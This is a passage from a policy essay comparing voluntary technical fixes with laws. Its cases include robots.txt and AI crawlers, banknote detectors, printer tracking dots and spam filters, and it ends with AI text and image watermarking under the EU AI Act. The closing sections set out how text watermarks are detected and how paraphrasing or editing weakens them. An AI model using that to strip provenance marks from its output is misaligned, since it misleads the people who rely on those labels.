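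AI companies upset this exchange. They collect pages to train models or answer questions, and a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may never visit the source. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, reported that about 13 percent of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 percent at the end of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figures cover only its customers' sites. Researchers at Duke University tested crawlers on their institution's websites in 2025 and found that bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter, and that crawlers for AI search seldom checked robots.txt. Both measurements probably miss the worst offenders, since a crawler can pretend to be an ordinary browser.

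The publisher Ziff Davis tried to give robots.txt legal force through the DMCA's ban on circumventing copy protection. It accused OpenAI of ignoring the files on the publisher's websites. The federal judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. The DMCA protects a measure only if it "effectively controls access", which means that a visitor has to apply some information, process or treatment, such as a password, to get in. According to the ruling, as quoted in MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025), a robots.txt file controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn.

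Barry Sookman's blog (2025) adds that the judge found no circumvention, because OpenAI had at most disregarded an instruction. In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim with further allegations about industry practice and changes OpenAI had made to its crawler. The decision binds no other judge, and Ziff Davis's main copyright claims did not depend on it. But if other courts follow it, publishers who want the DMCA's protection will have to put up a real barrier, such as a login page, which also keeps out readers and search engines. The law firm FKKS identifies breach of contract as the other main theory. For that claim, a publisher would probably have to show that the crawler's operator had agreed to the website's terms.

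European law gives robots.txt more weight. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, companies may copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, and owners can do so online in machine-readable form. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. In the code of practice that accompanies the Act, companies commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes a further commitment to publish details of their crawlers and automatically notify copyright owners of updates.

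The duty in the Act applies to companies even if they decline to sign the code. The European Commission gained the power to fine model providers only in August 2026, so it is too early to say whether enforcement will change what crawlers do. Robots.txt also works only at the website that posts it, so a photographer cannot use it to protect a picture that somebody else has uploaded to another site.

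### Copiers that refuse banknotes

By the early 1990s, colour copiers were good enough to worry central banks. Manufacturers responded with machines that recognise banknotes. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found part of the mechanism by experimenting with a copier that refused to copy money. The copier was reacting to five small circles at fixed distances from one another. Kuhn named the pattern the EURion constellation because he found it on euro notes and it reminded him of Orion.

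Designers hide the circles in the artwork. On one British £20 note they were the heads of musical notes, and on the American $20 bill they are the zeros in a scatter of tiny yellow 20s. The pattern only marks the paper as money and carries no serial number or other data. If a copier finds circles of the right size and spacing, it stops or prints a spoiled page.

Image-editing software uses a separate system, which a group of central banks developed and supplies free to manufacturers. In January 2004, after customers complained that Photoshop would not open pictures of banknotes, Adobe confirmed that it had added the banks' software to the latest version. The banks keep the method secret, even from the companies that install it. Tests by Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, suggested that Photoshop was detecting a digital watermark in the note's design, and showed that it was not using Kuhn's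 circles.

No general statute in the United States requires copiers or image editors to contain these detectors, but manufacturers had other reasons to cooperate. Governments were uneasy about colour copiers, and no company wanted its product to become known as the one forgers preferred. Detection cost manufacturers little and lost them hardly any sales. The people most likely to object were designers who wanted a picture of a banknote for an advertisement, and American law already required their colour illustrations to be one-sided and clearly larger or smaller than the real note.

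The pattern has appeared on banknotes since about 1996, and Photoshop has included the central banks' software for more than twenty years, but coverage has never been complete. Free image editors such as GIMP lack the software, as do old versions of Photoshop. The system's long life is also not evidence that it stops people from printing money at home. The US Secret Service traced less than 1 percent of the counterfeit notes passed in the country in 1995 to digital equipment. That share rose to around 40 percent by 2002 and close to 60 percent by 2013. Printers improved greatly over those years, and the share might have grown faster without detection.

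### Yellow dots on the page

Many colour laser printers and copiers add a code of faint dots to every page. Xerox developed its version in the 1980s. One of its researchers explained in 2004 that several countries had been reluctant to let the company sell colour machines that could copy money. Police who find a forged note can ask the manufacturer which machine printed it and who bought that machine, though the dots don't prevent counterfeiting.

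In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation deciphered the code that one series of Xerox printers adds to the page in yellow dots. The dots are about a tenth of a millimetre across, and their size and colour make them hard to see without blue light and a magnifying glass. The printer arranges them in a grid with 15 columns and 8 rows, and covers the page with copies of it. Seven positions in each column are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the eighth helps to detect reading errors. A column with dots at 16, 4 and 1 stands for 21. Separate columns give the minute, hour, day, month and year of printing, and the printer's serial number.

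Publicity weakened the dots. Buyers had not known that their printers were marking letters, leaflets and leaked documents as well as forgeries. In 2008 the European Commission acknowledged that the dots might infringe the right to privacy, but said that no specific law governed them. In June 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret NSA report with the dots still visible, and outside researchers used them to read the printer's serial number and the time of printing. The FBI had already arrested the source, Reality Winner. In its court filing, the FBI relied on records of who had printed the report and on her emails to the site, so the dots may have played no part in finding her.

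The case made the code widely known, and in 2018 researchers at the Dresden University of Technology released free software that hides it by adding more dots. People can also avoid the code by printing in black and white or using an inkjet printer, which does not usually add such dots. Manufacturers kept adding tracking codes, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation concluded in 2017 that probably all recent colour laser printers add one, though not always in yellow dots.

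### Why the banknote system survived

The banknote system may have survived because there are few manufacturers to persuade, the target is narrow, and counterfeiting carries heavy penalties. The small number of manufacturers clearly helped, since central banks could negotiate with a handful of copier companies and software publishers, whereas Do Not Track needed the cooperation of thousands of websites and advertisers. Similarly, robots.txt worked best when a few search engines did most of the crawling.

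The tracking dots help test the other two parts of the explanation. Like banknote detection, they came from a small group of manufacturers worried about counterfeiting, but they mark every colour page. They drew far more criticism than banknote detection, and researchers wrote software to counter them, yet manufacturers have kept them for about forty years. A narrow target therefore seems to explain why few people object to a system better than it explains why manufacturers keep it.

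The effect of the law's severity is harder to assess. In the United States a counterfeiter can go to prison for 20 years, but a company whose copier ignores the pattern does not face that penalty. The law probably helps indirectly, because it allows customers so little copying of banknotes that the detector blocks almost nothing lawful. A detector for copyrighted pictures would not have that advantage, because many people may lawfully copy them.

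The explanation leaves out another advantage the central banks had. They design every note, so they could put the pattern on all new money without persuading anyone else to send the signal. The manufacturers' own interests may have mattered most. Hardly anyone buys a copier to copy banknotes, but an advertising company that honoured Do Not Track would have given up data it used to make money.

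## Why firms offer a fix before a law, and what makes it last

Copier makers spent almost nothing to stop their machines from copying banknotes, but carmakers spent money fitting automatic brakes years before any law required them. Companies may make such fixes early because customers want them, because they help the company's reputation, or because the company hopes to avoid a stricter law.

### The least that will prevent a law

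Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built an economic model of that last motive. In their example, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the outcome determines how much more the firms must cut. Economists call forestalling a law "pre-emption", which is unrelated to the legal doctrine that protected Honda from Alexis Geier's lawsuit.

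Campaigning is expensive because people have to learn about the problem, find one another and agree on what to ask for. Firms can therefore offer less than a law would require and still leave consumers with no reason to fight. If V is the strength of the voluntary measure, consumers stay out of politics when

U_accept(V) ≥ U_campaign(V) − f

U_accept is consumers' welfare if they accept the measure. U_campaign is their welfare after a campaign, minus what they spend on lobbying, and f is each consumer's share of the cost of organising. Firms choose the smallest V that satisfies the condition, as long as it leaves them at least as much profit as doing nothing and fighting the campaign.

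Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, use a simpler version that makes the arithmetic easy. One environmental group stands for the public. A cut of size z is worth z to the group and costs the industry z². The regulator would propose a cut of 1/2, where benefit exceeds cost by the most. A campaign costs the group k, and the proposal then becomes law with probability p. Campaigning gains the group p(1/2 − V) on average, so it stays out once that gain is no greater than k. The smallest sufficient measure is

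V = 1/2 − k/p

Suppose the law has an even chance of passing. An industry that does nothing and faces a campaign then has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so it adopts the voluntary measure only if the measure costs less than that.

| Cost of campaigning (k) | Measure needed (V) | Cost of the measure (V²) | What the industry does | Group's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, and no campaign follows | 0 |
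| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.09 | Adopts the measure | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.16 | Nothing, and risks the law | 0.20 |

A stronger threat does not always produce more voluntary action. With k at 0.05, the industry acts if the law has a 15 percent or a 90 percent chance of passing, but not if the chance is 50 percent. When a law is unlikely, a small measure is enough to prevent a campaign. When a law is almost certain, even an expensive measure costs less than the law would.

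### When the public gains and when it loses

If campaigning costs 0.10, the group gets 0.30 from the voluntary measure, whereas a campaign against an industry that had done nothing would have brought it only 0.15 on average (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.10). Maxwell and colleagues prove a similar result for their fuller model. Consumers who campaign do better if firms have already made some cuts, because the total cuts end up larger and the consumers spend less on lobbying. If they prefer to accept the voluntary cuts instead of campaigning, they must be better off than if the firms had done nothing. The proof requires that neither side's lobbying greatly changes the effectiveness of the other's.

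By the same reasoning, helping the public to organise can leave it worse off. In the table, this happens when the cost of campaigning falls from 0.10 to 0.05, because the industry stops trying to prevent a law and accepts the risk that one will pass. Maxwell and colleagues therefore question whether governments should always subsidise consumer advocates. They also favour letting competitors coordinate on voluntary cuts, since a firm acting alone may hope that its rivals will make the cuts instead.

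*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2011) finds that a firm's early action improves social welfare if the regulator can only impose a rule, but reduces it if the regulator settles for a voluntary agreement.

Both pre-emption models also assume that firms cannot later withdraw or weaken the measure. Few of the older devices met that condition. If the measure in the middle row fell from 0.30 to less than 0.15, the group would get less than it could have expected from campaigning at the start. The group could campaign again, but it would have lost protection in the meantime.

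The model fits the braking pledge and Ford's and Chrysler's hope that interlocks would make the air bag requirement disappear. It does not explain why judges preferred filters or why officials waived export licences for weak encryption.

### Evidence that voluntary measures hold off laws

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on 17 toxic chemicals whose release American law did not then limit. Releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The economists took higher membership as a sign that regulation was more likely, but members of such groups can also put pressure on companies directly. A federal law had just made companies report their releases, and the bad publicity may have been enough to make them cut back.

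In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They found that hearing about modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In their 2017 working paper, they reported that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies joined.

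*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which corporate announcements sometimes increased support for legislation, depending on people's political views. These results are compatible with those of Malhotra and colleagues, who asked about rules that went further than what companies were already doing, because the legislation in these two studies would have required only existing company practice. A pledge may therefore help to pass a law that requires the same thing, but make a stricter law harder to pass.

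### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, above all after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed procedures a company should have but set no pollution targets. Companies graded their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

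King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined releases from 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared them with an estimate of what a plant of that size in that branch of the industry would normally release. They then compared how quickly members and other companies improved.

Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association looking only at its own members' totals could have reported success. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked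 dirtier because they reported their releases more fully.

Researchers have contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which twice gave the federal regulator its own assessments of a plant. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often on outsiders to check compliance.

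### Calculating protection

Responsible Care set out procedures, so its success depended on what each company did with them. For a device, it is possible to separate three sources of failure:

protection = coverage × (1 − bypass rate) × effectiveness where active

Cable companies blocked channels only for subscribers who asked, and fewer than 0.5 percent did. Even if the blocking worked perfectly and nobody got around it, it protected fewer than one subscribing household in 200.

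The seat belt interlock was compulsory, so every 1974 car had one when it left the factory. This calculation counts every unbelted driver as a bypass and uses the later estimate that a belt reduces deaths by about 45 percent. When 67 percent of drivers wore belts, protection was 1 × 0.67 × 0.45, or 30 percent. When belt use later fell to 29.2 percent, protection fell to 13 percent. But 28 percent of drivers wore belts in 1973 cars without an interlock, which already gave 13 percent protection. The interlock's own contribution had fallen from about 18 percentage points to less than one.

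The three terms multiply, so if any one is near zero, the others hardly matter. They can also affect one another. Making the interlock compulsory solved the coverage problem, but it put the device in the cars of people determined to disconnect it.

### The cases side by side

The last column shows the time from the decision that held back a rule to the adoption of a similar one. For web filters, this is the time from the first Supreme Court ruling against an age-based law to the ruling that upheld one.

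| Fix | Route of displacement | Who bore the cost | Who wanted it defeated | Did one bypass serve everyone? | Who maintained it | Legal backing | Years until the rule returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home web filters (US) | Court rulings | Parents | Some children | No | Filter companies | Only in schools and libraries | 28 (1997–2025) |
| Copy locks | Locks overrode copying exceptions | Paying customers | Customers and pirates | Yes | Sellers | Ban on breaking locks | Exceptions only partly restored |
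| 40-bit export encryption | Waived licence | Foreign customers | Customers and software companies | Yes | Nobody after 2000 | Export rules until 2000 | Never |
| Seat belt interlock | Delayed regulation | Drivers | Many drivers | No | Car owners | Compulsory for about a year | 13 (1971–1984) |
| Automatic braking pledge | Refused petition | Carmakers and buyers | Hardly anyone | No | Carmakers | None until 2024 | 7 (2017–2024) |
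| Hyundai and Kia software | Recall refused, mainly on other grounds | The companies, and owners' time | Thieves | Unclear | The companies and owners | None until the settlement | 2, by settlement (2023–2025) |
| P3P privacy codes | Agency delay, on weak evidence | Websites | Websites and advertisers | Yes | Websites and Microsoft | Deception law, unused | About 20 (2001–2021, California) |
| Banknote detection | None | Copier and software makers | Counterfeiters | Yes, for image editing | Central banks | None for the detector | No rule displaced |

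How soon a legal rule returns does not show how well the fix worked. The braking rule came back after seven years even though the carmakers had kept their promise. American courts blocked mandatory age checks for decades, regardless of how many families used filters.

### Which explanations survive

Users' incentives explain much of why some devices lasted and others didn't. Drivers disconnected interlocks, but hardly anyone wants to disable automatic brakes. Incentives weren't enough for Hyundai and Kia owners, though. They had good reason to want the anti-theft software, but most were slow to get it. People are unlikely to bypass a device they want, but they may never install it.

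A small number of firms makes agreement easier, as it did for banknote detection, but it does not make the result last. Four major record companies dominated music and still abandoned their locks, and Clipper failed even though only one manufacturer made complete products. A small number is not essential at the start either. Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that firms joined a voluntary pollution programme more readily in industries with many competitors.

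An easily copied bypass makes an engineering fix fail faster only when many people want to use it. A single program opened DVDs for everybody, but owners had to disable seat-belt interlocks one car at a time, and belt use fell anyway. Anyone can download an image editor without banknote detection, yet central banks still consider the system worth having.

Upkeep matters most when opponents or the surrounding technology keep changing. Web filters became outdated as the web grew, and weak encryption became dangerous after people had stopped thinking about it. But sellers maintained the digital locks on their music, and this did not make customers dislike the locks any less.

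Legal backing has the most mixed record. It probably helped Global Privacy Control, but it did not save the interlock, the music locks or P3P. It seems to work when someone enforces it against the people who can defeat the fix. The interlock rule bound carmakers, but car owners disconnected the interlocks.

The fixes in the table protected people well for long only when those able to defeat them had little desire to, or faced an enforced law. Eight cases that weren't chosen at random can only suggest this pattern.

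### Spam filters and the 2003 law

Spam tests that pattern, because senders had a strong motive to defeat filters and many ignored the law. According to figures quoted by Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, spam grew from 7 percent of all email in April 2001 to 50 percent in September 2003. Congress responded with the CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004. The Act required commercial senders to identify themselves accurately, give a physical address and let recipients opt out of further messages, but it did not require senders to ask permission first.

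Few spammers complied with the CAN-SPAM Act. The email security company MX Logic found that 7 percent of commercial messages met the Act's requirements at the end of 2004 and less than 1 percent in 2006, according to the business magazine CFO. The FTC reported in *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) that legitimate marketers complied in large numbers. Both findings can be true if lawbreakers sent most of the mail.

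The FTC also found that the volume of spam sent had begun to level off, while the amount reaching inboxes had fallen. It credited better filters for that fall. The law acts on senders, so it cannot easily explain a drop that happened between sending and delivery. *FTC: CAN-SPAM Is Working* (Mark, 2005) reports that the FTC admitted filters might also have done more than the law to reduce the overall volume.

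Users noticed less of an improvement. Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam, but the harmful impact of unsolicited messages is diminishing for them* describes a January 2005 survey in which users said they were receiving more spam, though the share who said it had made them use email less fell to 22 percent, from 29 percent a year earlier.

Spam filters avoided the problems that weakened other devices. Email providers ran them centrally, so customers did not have to install anything, and nine providers held over 60 percent of American consumer accounts. Spammers could share a new trick, but a provider could also update its filter for every customer at once. Providers had a commercial reason to keep updating their filters, because spam drove customers away and filled their servers. Unlike Do Not Track, a filter did not depend on the sender's cooperation.

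The law still helped. It let providers sue spammers and left providers free to decide which mail to carry. The FTC asked the computer scientist Matthew Bishop for an independent assessment, and he concluded in *Spam and the CAN-SPAM Act* that the Act made it easier to block mail from senders who obeyed it. He thought filters were of limited use against senders who tried to evade them, which is why the filters needed constant updating. The filters outperformed a weak statute, but they might have compared less well with one that required consent.

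### The case for legislating less

Waiting for a law also has drawbacks, and the braking pledge spared car buyers some of that wait. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study of companies, activists and regulators, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Whether the saving is worth the delay depends on how much protection the voluntary measure gives in the meantime.

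The displaced rule might also have done little. The blocked American law on web pornography, for example, could hardly have reached foreign sites. Sometimes a voluntary agreement displaces nothing, because the better rule was never available. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argue that governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has made a pollution tax impossible.

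Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and opposes most new technology statutes, whether or not a device could replace them. He argues that inventions from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation. In his view, lawmakers cannot know how a technology will develop, large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and agencies are slow to correct mistakes. He would rely on the general law of fraud, contract and injury, which judges can apply to new facts, and change it rarely and modestly.

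Several of the older cases support him. Congress's 1992 copy-control law soon became obsolete. Congress also limited seat belt warnings to eight seconds, and that limit lasted for decades. A detailed federal rule blocked Geier's ordinary product liability claim. Hyundai and Kia owners also got compensation through lawsuits when NHTSA would not order a recall.

But general law usually works only when an injured person can prove the harm and find someone to sue. That requirement was the main obstacle for the customers who sued Amazon over its privacy codes. Lawsuits also couldn't have replaced seat belt laws, because a driver who doesn't buckle up mostly injures herself.

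American pollution law is another difficulty for Dickinson's preference for general rules. The legal scholar Victor Flatt, quoted in *How technological solutions changed the perception of environmental harm and law* (2016), says that in 1972 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on toxic water pollutants that would protect health with an "ample margin of safety". Five years later the agency had proposed limits for nine pollutants and completed none. Congress then told it to base the limits on the best available technology. Flatt writes that technology standards reduced pollution much better in some areas. Regulators could measure what came out of a pipe more easily than they could establish a safe dose, so the health standard's failure shows that a broad principle can be harder to apply than a specific technical requirement. The health standard came from a statute,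 however, so its failure does not count against judge-made law.

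## Watermarks and provenance labels on AI output

AI companies can mark their systems' output with a watermark in the content itself or with provenance metadata, a signed record attached to a file that describes how the file was made or edited. Both make it harder to pass off machine-made text and pictures as human work. Marking was largely voluntary until August 2026, when the European Union made it compulsory. We can therefore compare what companies did with much the same technology before and after it had legal backing.

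### Hiding a signal in word choices

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a random number determines the next one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey", and readers seldom care which.

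In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, found a way to hide a signal in these choices. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* describes replacing the random number with one that a program calculates from a secret key and the last few tokens. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can recalculate them later from the text, without the prompt or the model.

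The program calculates a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. If the model gives a token probability p, the program chooses the token with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and "grey" has 0.4. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.4, "overcast" has the higher score, 0.31 to 0.10. If the number for "grey" is 0.8 instead, "grey" has the higher score, 0.57 to 0.31.

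As Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TextSeal*, the rule chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, averaged over possible keys. The token with the largest r^(1/p) is also the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p, which behaves like the waiting time for a bus that arrives at random at an average rate of p. With one such bus for each token, the chance that a particular bus comes first is its rate divided by the combined rate. The probabilities add up to 1, so that chance is p.

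To test a text, the detector calculates r for each token and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r) to get a score. Unmarked text is unrelated to the key, so each term has a mean and standard deviation of 1. Over n tokens, the score averages n with a standard deviation of √n. Marked text scores higher because the rule favours tokens with a large r.

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, scores 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. A threshold of 234 would wrongly flag 1 percent of such passages. If every token in a marked passage was an even choice between two words, the program always picked the one with the larger r, which raises the average term from 1 to 1.5 and the average score to 300. That is seven standard deviations above the unmarked average, so the detector catches practically every passage. If only one token in ten offered such a choice, the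 average score is 210 and the detector catches about one passage in twenty.

Short or factual passages carry little signal for the same mathematical reason. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the key cannot affect the choice of word. Anthropic also expects a weaker mark in computer code, because a program may fail if one term changes. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson is more optimistic about code, since programmers can choose variable names and often have several ways to solve the same small problem.

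### Google's tournament

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and Anthropic has adapted for its Claude models, also uses a secret key but chooses words through a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the steps:

1. The program draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities. A likely token may appear more than once.
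2. The key and the previous four tokens determine a 0 or a 1 for each token in each round.
3. Candidates meet in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and chance settles ties.
4. The winners meet in the next round, with new zeros and ones, until one token remains.

Three rounds need eight candidates. The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would need about a billion candidates, so the software has to calculate the outcome without drawing them all. The detector averages the zeros and ones of the tokens in a text, and unmarked text averages about 0.5.

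Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give a formula for the first round. If C is the probability that two draws from the model produce the same token, the winner has a 1 with probability

1/2 + (1 − C)/4

For two equally likely words, C is 0.5 and the result is 0.625. When the model is certain of the next word, C is 1 and the result is 0.5, the same as for unmarked text.

The tournament avoids a drawback of Aaronson's rule, which always gives the same answer to the same prompt and key. Sander and colleagues at Meta solved that problem by switching at random between two keys. Researchers at Google and Meta each report that their own method is easier to detect than the other. The evidence on quality is better. Google compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, some watermarked and some not, and found no statistically significant difference.

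### Marks in pictures and records attached to files

A picture has far more room for a hidden pattern than a sentence does. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can alter the finished pixels or build the pattern into the random noise from which the generator starts. The pattern can also carry information, such as which model or user produced the image, much as a printer's tracking dots carry a serial number.

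An image watermark has to survive compression, cropping and resizing. It should also be hard to forge, because someone who copied a genuine mark onto another picture could give that picture a false origin. A mark can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

The leading standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, OpenAI and several news organisations. A camera, editing program or AI system attaches a record to the file and signs it cryptographically. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. A valid signature is much firmer evidence than a watermark score because checking it does not depend on probabilities.

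A provenance record is separate from the picture, so ordinary handling of the file can remove it. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that a missing record would be suspicious only if nearly all genuine pictures had one. They also contrast digital signatures, which should fail when someone alters the document, with AI watermarks, which should still be detectable after considerable changes.

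### Voluntary marking, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House to develop watermarks or other ways for users to tell when sound or pictures came from AI. The promise did not cover text. That autumn President Joe Biden ordered federal agencies to develop labelling standards, but the Trump administration later revoked the order.

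OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype of Aaronson's text watermark in 2022, and a few hundred tokens were usually enough to detect it. Aaronson hoped the company would include it in future releases. The Decoder (2024), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported in August that the tool had been ready for about a year and that OpenAI was still holding it back.

Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the newspaper's account of two surveys from April 2023. In one, which OpenAI commissioned, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69 percent of ChatGPT users expected such a tool to cause false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

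People do not always do what they say in surveys, so OpenAI might have lost fewer customers than the survey suggested. The Gemini experiment does not show how many would have left, because its users were rating answers, not choosing between companies. OpenAI also gave other reasons for waiting. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* reports the company's concern that a watermark could stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language. Aaronson, who wanted the watermark released, recalls that the company's leaders worried mostly about customers leaving.

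The survey question described the risk that a company would lose customers if it marked its text and its competitors did not. Willison argued that marking by one company would not stop cheating, because a determined cheat could use another company's model. The carmakers that pledged automatic braking had a much easier decision, since hardly any customer would prefer a car without it.

*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) identifies only three companies that had put invisible watermarks into use by September 2025, two years after the White House promise: Google, Meta and Amazon. Google's marks covered text, images and audio, while Meta had announced them only for images. Several other companies had added C2PA metadata or said they would.

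There is little sign that the promises displaced a law. Fábrega and colleagues collected 43 bills and laws on labelling AI content, all but one American, from the three years to January 2025. Only seven had passed. Most of the others expired when the legislative session ended, as many bills on every subject do. Louisiana's governor vetoed one, citing free speech and the need for more study.

### Europe requires the mark

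The European Union made the technical fix a legal requirement. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires companies that provide AI systems generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with others, as far as is technically feasible given the cost and the state of the art. The duty does not cover standard editing that leaves the user's material substantially unchanged.

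The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* fills in the details. Six independent experts led the drafting, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026. Under the code, pictures, sound and video generally need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Text needs a watermark only if it is longer than 200 tokens, and it doesn't need metadata because it cannot reliably keep it.

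Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey Article 50 either way. Delbianco and colleagues explain that a company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods satisfy the law, and may face more requests for information from regulators. Anthropic counted about 190 signatories. Information Age lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to the rules.

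The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but a regulation adopted in July gave systems already on the market until 2 December. That grace period has only just ended, so there is no record of enforcement yet.

Anthropic announced on 14 August that future Claude models would watermark their text. It applied the mark worldwide because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". Software companies had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they sold weak encryption everywhere to satisfy American export rules. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that customers cannot turn the mark off. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists models as old as Claude Opus 3 as watermarked, although six older ones may not carry the mark reliably under some settings.

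OpenAI followed on 5 October with a system called textGrain, with narrower coverage. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the company would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union, while business customers who use its models through their own software could opt in anywhere.

These events are strong evidence that the law caused the change. OpenAI had already had a working prototype for almost four years. Anthropic names the AI Act as its reason, and OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text in the region where the law applies. The Act passed in 2024, but neither company announced a text watermark until the duty took effect. Global Privacy Control, which was also backed by a law, showed a similar pattern.

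Apart from the change in the law, watermarking had become cheaper and less risky for other companies by 2026, because Google had published SynthID-Text and shown that it worked on a very large service. Google also marked Gemini's text before the law required it, so not every company needs a mandate. But the law did remove the condition in OpenAI's survey question that rivals would not mark their text, at least in Europe, where the main rivals now had to. Wide coverage among large providers still does not mean that most AI text in circulation carries a detectable mark.

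### What a match can establish

A match on Claude's detector means Claude was probably involved at some point. The detector cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. If a person writes an essay in Polish and Claude translates it, the English version carries the mark throughout, because Claude chose every English word. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, there may be too few changes to detect.

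Failing to find a mark establishes even less, because the text may be too short or too heavily edited, or it may come from another company's model, which has a different key. Anthropic says its mark contains nothing that could identify a user, organisation or conversation.

### How well the marks survive

OpenAI has published unusually specific test results for its text watermark detector. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector caught about 80 percent of watermarked 200-token passages when OpenAI set it to flag 1 percent of unmarked ones. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17 percent.

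Editing does more damage than the number of changed words suggests. Each token's number depends on the tokens before it, so replacing one token also spoils the numbers for the next few. Delbianco and colleagues calculate what happens if an editor who does not know the key replaces a share d of the tokens at random. When each number depends on the previous four tokens, the share of terms that still carry the signal is

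(1 − d)^5

With a quarter of the tokens replaced, that is 0.75^5, or 24 percent. In the earlier example of 200 even choices, the average score would fall from 300 to about 224, below the threshold, and the detector would catch about a quarter of the passages instead of nearly all of them. OpenAI's method may differ in detail, but its results show the same kind of drop.

Losing 76 percent of the signal also hurts detection more than shortening the text by 76 percent, because the detector cannot identify which terms survived and has to add up all 200, including those that are now only noise. In a simulation, Delbianco and colleagues found that ignoring this overstated the amount of editing a watermark could tolerate by a factor of nearly two. They warn that after ordinary editing, a passage near the code's 200-token minimum may be too short for a firm conclusion.

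People seldom replace words at random, however. A student may rewrite only the introduction, so the later paragraphs keep their full signal. Sander and colleagues designed their detector to search for marked stretches inside longer documents. It still found them with confidence when there was about ten times as much unmarked text as marked text.

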